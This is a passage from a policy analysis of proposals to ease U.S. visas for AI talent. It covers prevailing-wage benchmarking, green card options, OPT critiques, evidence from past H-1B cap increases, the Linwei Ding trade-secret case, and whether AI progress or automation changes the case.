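IFP is also trying to change the wage levels. These levels determine the prevailing wage, which is the minimum an employer must pay an H-1B worker, and the number of entries an applicant gets in the lottery. The Labor Department's March 2026 proposal would raise the thresholds for these levels, require higher pay, and leave some applicants with fewer entries.

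The Institute for Progress's *A Prescription for Fixing the Prevailing Wage System* (2026) calls this approach "Blind Benchmarking". It prefers "Experience Benchmarking", which would compare a foreign worker with people in the same occupation and area who have similar education and experience. A new PhD's offer would then be judged against what other new PhDs earn. The department's current survey does not record education or experience, but Neufeld and Nice say in *Improving the integrity of worker protections with evidence-based prevailing wage reform* (2026) that the government could produce the figures by linking tax returns to employment records it already has.

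This would affect different people than a uniform increase would. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Experience Benchmarking Alternative to the 2026 H-1B Prevailing Wage Rule* (2026) finds that most of those who failed to qualify would be mid-career technology workers with bachelor's degrees. Of those who failed to qualify, 20.5 percent had held F-1 visas, compared with 46.7 percent of applicants above the lowest level. The typical offer that fell short would have to rise by about 26 percent to qualify.

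The Center for Immigration Studies, which favors lower immigration, sees some value in the idea because it would give employers less discretion over wage levels. But its *Proposed Rule Would Raise Wage Levels for Certain Visa Programs* warns of new opportunities for abuse and possible harm to recent American graduates. Of IFP's proposals, this one has come closest to adoption. The Labor Department included it in the March proposal as an alternative to its main plan, and it was still under consideration in July, according to IFP's *Experience Matters* (2026).

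### Green cards

IFP's green card proposals range from paperwork to new categories of immigrant.

| Proposal | What would change | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule A | AI occupations would join a list that now covers only nurses and physical therapists | Labor Department |
| Special handling | Companies could obtain labor certification through their own competitive search, as universities do for teaching posts | Labor Department |
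| Recapture | The government would issue more than 300,000 green cards that Congress authorized but agencies never used | The administration, according to IFP |
| Merit pool | The highest-paid qualified applicants would receive new green cards | Congress |
| Points-based pilot | Applicants would compete on a score for traits such as salary, education and language | Congress |
| Conditional green cards | Vetted nationals of allied countries could work on defense-funded projects | Congress |
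| Office of Talent Assessment | A new office would find and recruit top scientists, with 80 green cards a year | Congress |

Schedule A and special handling would spare AI employers much of the labor certification process but add no green cards. An Indian graduate whose employer used them would join the queue sooner, but the Congressional Research Service estimated in 2020 that Indians in the advanced-degree category faced a wait of 195 years, which would grow to 436 by 2030. The unused green cards would help more, but they equal less than a third of the million-plus approved petitions in the backlog, and many would go to workers' families.

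Congress could end the limit on each country's share, but Neufeld opposes doing that alone. The same agency projected that most other nationalities in this category would then wait 37 years by 2030 instead of one. He wants to issue more green cards, and suggests exempting some people from the caps, such as STEM PhDs and anyone with a job offer above, say, $200,000. But he rejects the popular idea of "stapling" a green card to every diploma, because it would reward low-quality colleges for selling immigration rather than education, a problem he says Britain and Canada have already had.

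A points system that gives too much weight to degrees carries a similar risk. Neufeld also draws a lesson from Canada and Australia, which added points for job offers after immigrants selected without offers struggled to find suitable work.

The talent office is modeled on Project Paperclip, through which the United States recruited German scientists after the Second World War. IFP first asked the Defense Department to start "Project Paperclip 2.0." In 2026 testimony, Neufeld asked Congress to create an office that would work with intelligence agencies to identify and vet candidates. Eighty green cards a year would barely affect the backlog, but they could matter in a field where a few hundred people are in exceptional demand. The Defense Department already has 100 special H-1B visas for researchers on certain cooperative projects and uses only about 30 percent of them, so a lack of visas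 is not the only obstacle.

Conditional green cards would go to people from the Five Eyes countries (the English-speaking intelligence allies), the Quad (which includes India) and selected NATO members. The idea comes from the House committee on competition with China. It would open defense research to many Indian engineers waiting in the green card queue, but not to Chinese researchers, who are the largest group among elite AI researchers.

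The AI Action Plan left out visa reform, and in March 2026 Neufeld was still asking Congress for the merit pool, the conditional green cards and the talent office.

### What pay misses

Neufeld calls compensation the right basis for merit selection because it is observable and hard to game. But it is a poor guide to the value of a university researcher, whose discoveries may mostly benefit people other than her employer. Ranking H-1B applicants by compensation would do little harm to these researchers, since universities and nonprofit research organizations are exempt from the cap. Other nonprofits are subject to the cap and would have to outbid technology companies. A limited merit pool awarded purely by pay would be harder on academics, because professors would compete directly with engineers at those companies. An exemption for STEM PhDs would largely solve this problem.

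Young startups often pay partly in shares. Compensation ranking can in principle count those shares, which wage levels cannot, but no one can reliably value shares in a company that has yet to raise money. Neufeld says he has no data on startup salaries and cannot tell whether the ranking would hurt startups. Startups might still do better than under the random lottery, because many low-paying IT firms would drop out. But those whose salaries fell below the cutoff would have no chance, whereas either lottery gives them one.

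Pay is also a weak indicator of talent early in a career. Neufeld's age adjustment would help young applicants who already have a good job offer, but not a gifted student without one. He therefore proposes that government scouts look for winners of science olympiads and other promising young scientists. This is a sensible addition, but it means trusting officials to recognize talent that employers are not yet paying for.

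Zachary Arnold of CSET notes that many leading figures in American AI came as children, dependents or refugees, so no employer could have chosen them. This is a reason not to cut family and refugee admissions to make room for merit-based green cards. It doesn't justify keeping the H-1B lottery, because everyone in that lottery already has a job offer. Neufeld mostly proposes additional green cards, and he cites the RAISE Act as a warning, because it would have raised immigrants' average skills but cut their numbers so much that projected economic growth fell.

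## What are the strongest objections, and how well are they answered?

### Do the visas hurt American workers?

Fishman (2025), in *OPT Needs to End*, argues for abolishing OPT, the program through which most new foreign PhDs start work in the United States. Fishman, who writes for the Center for Immigration Studies, objects partly to how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) expanded the program, and regards the expansion as contempt for Congress. Congress capped the H-1B at 65,000 in 1990 and later raised the cap only for short periods, because it expected American students to fill the jobs. In 2007 a Microsoft lobbyist met the secretary of homeland security at a dinner party, then wrote to him suggesting a longer OPT as a way around the visa shortage. The next year DHS gave STEM graduates another 17 months of OPT without first asking for public comment, and cited the H-1B cap as a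 reason.

A court threw out the 2008 rule because DHS had skipped public comment. DHS replaced it in 2016 with the current 24-month extension, which a federal appeals court upheld in 2022. That ruling answers Fishman's legal objection, but IFP's economic arguments do not address his complaint about who should decide how many foreigners may work in the country. Someone who shares that complaint could also object to Schedule A and the other changes IFP wants agencies to make without Congress.

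Fishman also argues that OPT workers are artificially cheap because their employers generally do not have to pay the prevailing wage, and many employers and graduates are exempt from Social Security and Medicare taxes. IFP agrees with him about the taxes, which total 15.3 percent of wages, split between employer and worker. Foreign students do not owe them during their first five calendar years in the country. According to IFP's *The Cost of the OPT FICA Exemption* (2026), a recent master's graduate on OPT earns about $102,000, so an employer saves roughly $7,800 a year by hiring one who is exempt. IFP acknowledges that the savings can give companies a reason to prefer foreigners to Americans.

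A bill from Senator Tom Cotton would end the exemption. IFP does not explicitly endorse the bill, but it criticizes the exemption as a subsidy that mostly benefits less-skilled graduates. It estimates that closing it would raise $27 billion to $36 billion over ten years, assuming that just as many graduates would still work on OPT. The change would barely affect PhDs, because they have usually been in the country for more than five years when they graduate. Only 5 percent of their time on the STEM extension is exempt, compared with 88 percent for master's graduates. Ending the exemption would therefore answer one of Fishman's complaints with little harm to AI research, whereas DHS's proposed OPT fees would be the same for PhDs as for everyone else.

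The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank that focuses on low- and middle-income workers, mainly criticizes the terms on which H-1B workers are employed. Its *EPI comment on DOL proposed rule to update the prevailing wage methodology* (2026) objects that the two lowest wage levels let employers pay less than the local median for the occupation, and that 63 percent of H-1B positions are at those levels. The workers are also in a weak position to ask for higher pay. Someone who loses her job has 60 days to find another or leave the country, and her employer decides whether to sponsor her green card. EPI cites an estimate that 9.4 percent of visa holders leave their employer in a year, less than half the rate for comparable Americans. It wants the lowest wage level raised to the median.

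Much of this supports IFP's green card proposals, because a permanent resident can quit without risking her right to stay. Ranking H-1B applicants by compensation would also exclude many of the low-paid jobs that EPI objects to. The two groups do disagree over experience benchmarking, IFP's plan to compare a foreign worker's pay with that of similarly qualified people. EPI says the Labor Department's version would estimate experience from age, which misjudges women who have taken time out of work, and would let companies pay young foreigners less than older Americans for the same job. Linking tax and employment records, as IFP suggests, might solve the first problem but would not solve the second, because the method is meant to allow lower pay for less experience.

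Economists disagree about whether H-1B workers are underpaid. Fishman notes that new H-1B workers in computing were promised an average of $99,000 in 2023, 25 percent less than the average software developer earned, but the developer average includes people with decades of experience. Estimates of how H-1B workers' pay compares with that of similar Americans range from the large shortfall that George Borjas estimates to the small premium that Clemens (2026), in *Immigrant-Native Wage Gaps and Immigration Tariffs*, finds in the same data. A study by He and Ozimek (2026) finds that younger H-1B workers earn more than similar Americans and older ones earn less.

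Part of the dispute is about how to adjust wages for inflation. In *Revised Version of H-1B Wage Gap Paper Available* (2026), Borjas concedes that other methods can halve the pay gap he finds, though he considers them mistaken. He also compares newly hired foreigners with Americans who may have been in their jobs for years, and estimates that correcting for this would narrow the gap from 15.5 to 12.6 percent. But even a large pay gap would not prove that Americans had lost work or income.

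### What happened when Congress raised the cap?

A better test is what happened to Americans when the number of visas rose sharply. Congress raised the H-1B cap from 65,000 to 115,000 for fiscal year 1999 and to 195,000 for 2001, then let it fall back in 2004. The increases authorized about 490,000 extra visas, although employers did not use all of them after the dot-com crash.

Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Effects of H-1B Immigration on the U.S. Economy*, measured how many extra H-1B places each industry could expect per 100 existing workers. It was about 13 in computer systems design and far fewer in most other industries. The economists compared each industry with a weighted mix of others whose workers had similar education and whose incomes had followed a similar path until 2000. They did this because industries that relied on H-1B workers had already been growing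 faster during the technology boom, so a simple comparison would have credited the visas with some of the boom's effects.

The economists found no robust evidence that the extra visas displaced American-born college graduates. American-born engineers, defined as college graduates in STEM jobs, did lose some pay. In Freedom Frequency, a Hoover Institution publication, the economists write that this loss was modest and faded within a decade. Over the same decade, college graduates in other jobs in those industries gained about five times as much in percentage terms as the engineers lost. In computer systems design, these graduates' incomes rose by about 15 percent in the long run.

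Abramitzky and colleagues found that earnings also rose in industries that buy from the exposed ones, but they detected no rise in industries that sell to them. Their estimates imply that workers in insurance, a typical heavy buyer, gained 1.6 percent relative to workers in child day care during the 2010s. They take the difference between buyers and suppliers as a sign that H-1B workers made their industries more productive, because a larger labor supply alone should have affected suppliers too.

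Doran, Gelber and Isen found a less favorable result when they compared companies that won and lost H-1B lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007. Each additional H-1B worker crowded out about 1.5 other workers at the company. Both findings could be right, since a worker whom one company doesn't hire may find a job at another, which only a study of whole industries would show. A later lottery study, which Abramitzky and colleagues cite, found that pay rose by 3 to 5 percent for most of a winning company's existing staff and fell only for long-serving American graduates.

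The industry study may still overstate the gains. When the economists tested their method on years in which nothing had changed, it removed just over half of the bias in a simple comparison if it had at least six earlier years of data, but only 12 percent if it had two. Their main income results rely on only three earlier censuses, so some of the apparent gain could be due to the technology boom. They reply that a boom should have raised engineers' pay the most, which did not happen. That makes the boom a less likely explanation, but the evidence that engineers suffered no lasting harm is more convincing than the estimate of how much everyone else gained.

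The patent findings are a bigger problem for IFP. Abramitzky and colleagues found no increase in patents or citations in the industries that received the extra workers, and Doran and colleagues found at most a modest effect on innovation at the companies that won the lottery. IFP's claim that immigrants account for about a third of American innovation comes from Bernstein and co-authors, whose estimate relies on patents and covers immigrants already in the country. The cap increase shows the effect of adding H-1B workers, which was roughly zero for patents. An influential earlier study found that H-1B workers raised patenting, but Abramitzky and colleagues trace the extra patents mostly to industries that hire very few of these workers.

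This result does not show that leading AI researchers contribute little, because the patent data cover only publicly traded companies, many software improvements are never patented, and changes in the cap do not affect university researchers, who are exempt. But it weakens the case for admitting more ordinary H-1B workers as an innovation policy. They seem to raise productivity by doing skilled work well, which is a good economic reason to admit them. The argument for an easier O-1A, or for green cards for exceptional researchers, needs other evidence.

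### Can foreign employees steal AI secrets?

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Three years later, while a Chinese technology startup was trying to recruit him, he began copying confidential files to a personal account. He took more than 2,000 pages on the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train large AI models, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. He also founded his own company in China, told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and applied to a government talent program in Shanghai.

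A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and economic espionage. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge wrote that the evidence showed the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, and he is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

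The case is a serious problem for a strategy that combines recruiting talent with chip export controls, because the files described the kind of computing system the controls are meant to keep out of China. The thief copied them for about a year despite being neither skilled nor, as far as the court could tell, working for a government.

IFP implicitly acknowledges the risk, since its talent office and its conditional green cards would both involve vetting. Vetting could catch someone with existing ties to a foreign government or military, but it would probably have missed Ding, who began stealing three years after Google hired him. Limits on what employees can see and copy would do more to prevent that kind of theft, and would also protect against theft by American employees and hackers.

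Limiting the conditional green cards to allied countries reduces the risk further, but it excludes Chinese researchers. IFP suggests recruiting from Chinese laboratories, which would take knowledge away from China and bring it to the United States. However, the Chinese government could put pressure on these recruits through any relatives or former colleagues still in China.

It is unclear how much recruiting more researchers from rival countries would increase theft. Theft would rise with their number if each posed the same small risk, but a few thousand more honest researchers would make little difference if theft depended mainly on how many agents a foreign intelligence service could manage. One conviction is not enough to show which is true, especially since successful thieves may never be caught.

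Most of the Chinese researchers Sheehan and Zhuang tracked stayed at American institutions, and keeping such people out would give Chinese companies a chance to hire them. A company could instead reserve its most sensitive work for people who have passed stricter checks and give other recruits different work. That would be safer, though the best researchers might refuse a job that kept them away from the most interesting problems.

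### Would more talent make AI more dangerous?

People who fear advanced AI may oppose these visas for the same reason IFP supports them. If more talent helps American companies build powerful systems sooner, there will be less time to learn how to control them. China might respond by investing more, which would give both countries a reason to neglect safety.

The same fears can also be a reason to support visa reform. The American government can order only companies within its reach to slow down, and it will hesitate to do so if China is close behind. If most of the world's best researchers worked in the United States, it could slow AI development without losing its lead. Recruits from China would help most, because their departure would slow Chinese companies too.

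Some people who take catastrophic risks from AI seriously do support such visas. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recommend easier immigration for AI scientists to keep the United States competitive. But they also expect rivals to sabotage any country's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. If they are right, a large American lead might provoke sabotage rather than allow time for caution.

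The case for concentrating talent in the United States also depends on a government that wants to slow down. IFP's goal is for the United States to lead, and nothing in its visa proposals would make a future administration use that lead to proceed cautiously. The United States is also unlikely to concentrate enough talent, since by Carnegie's count China already employs more elite researchers, and many of them have never left China.

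For similar reasons, the reforms would probably not speed up AI very much. Most foreign PhDs already stay, so easier visas would add fairly few researchers to American companies. Where the new researchers work may matter more than how many there are. Ranking H-1B applicants by compensation would favor the companies that pay most, and in AI those are largely the ones competing to build the most powerful systems. Universities and nonprofit research organizations could still hire safety researchers outside the cap, but a for-profit safety startup would have to outbid much richer competitors.

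### Will AI replace the researchers?

AI could also weaken the case for recruiting researchers by doing their work. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined this at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR measured the pace of research, so any conclusion about visas is an inference.

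If AI systems can write the code, run the experiments and analyze the results, a company needs fewer people for each project. Computing power would then limit progress more than staff would, and chip export controls would matter more relative to immigration. The benefits of the H-1B look especially vulnerable because Abramitzky and colleagues attribute them to skilled people doing specialized tasks well, and METR measured the faster progress on well-specified tasks.

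At the same time, the few best researchers could become more valuable. Someone who chooses which problem to attack, or notices that a promising result is wrong, can achieve more when thousands of AI agents carry out her ideas. The huge pay packages that companies offered in 2025 are consistent with this, but they came before most of the acceleration that METR measured. AI may also eventually learn to choose problems and catch errors itself. If human judgment remains scarce for some years, automation strengthens the case for the O-1A and the talent office but weakens the case for a larger H-1B program.

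If AI is about to transform research, delay also does more harm. A researcher who joins the green card queue now could wait a decade or more, by which time AI might do most of her present job. An O-1A visa could bring her to an American laboratory while her skills still matter. Quick changes to temporary visas would then do more for AI policy than green cards that arrive in the late 2030s, although the green cards may still be worthwhile for other reasons.

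Automation would also strengthen the labor objection. The Economic Policy Institute points out that recent computer science graduates already have one of the highest unemployment rates of any major, and it expects AI to reduce demand for them further. These graduates compete with many H-1B workers for the same entry-level jobs. The engineers whom Abramitzky and colleagues studied recovered from their losses while demand for programmers kept growing, and today's graduates may not see the same growth.
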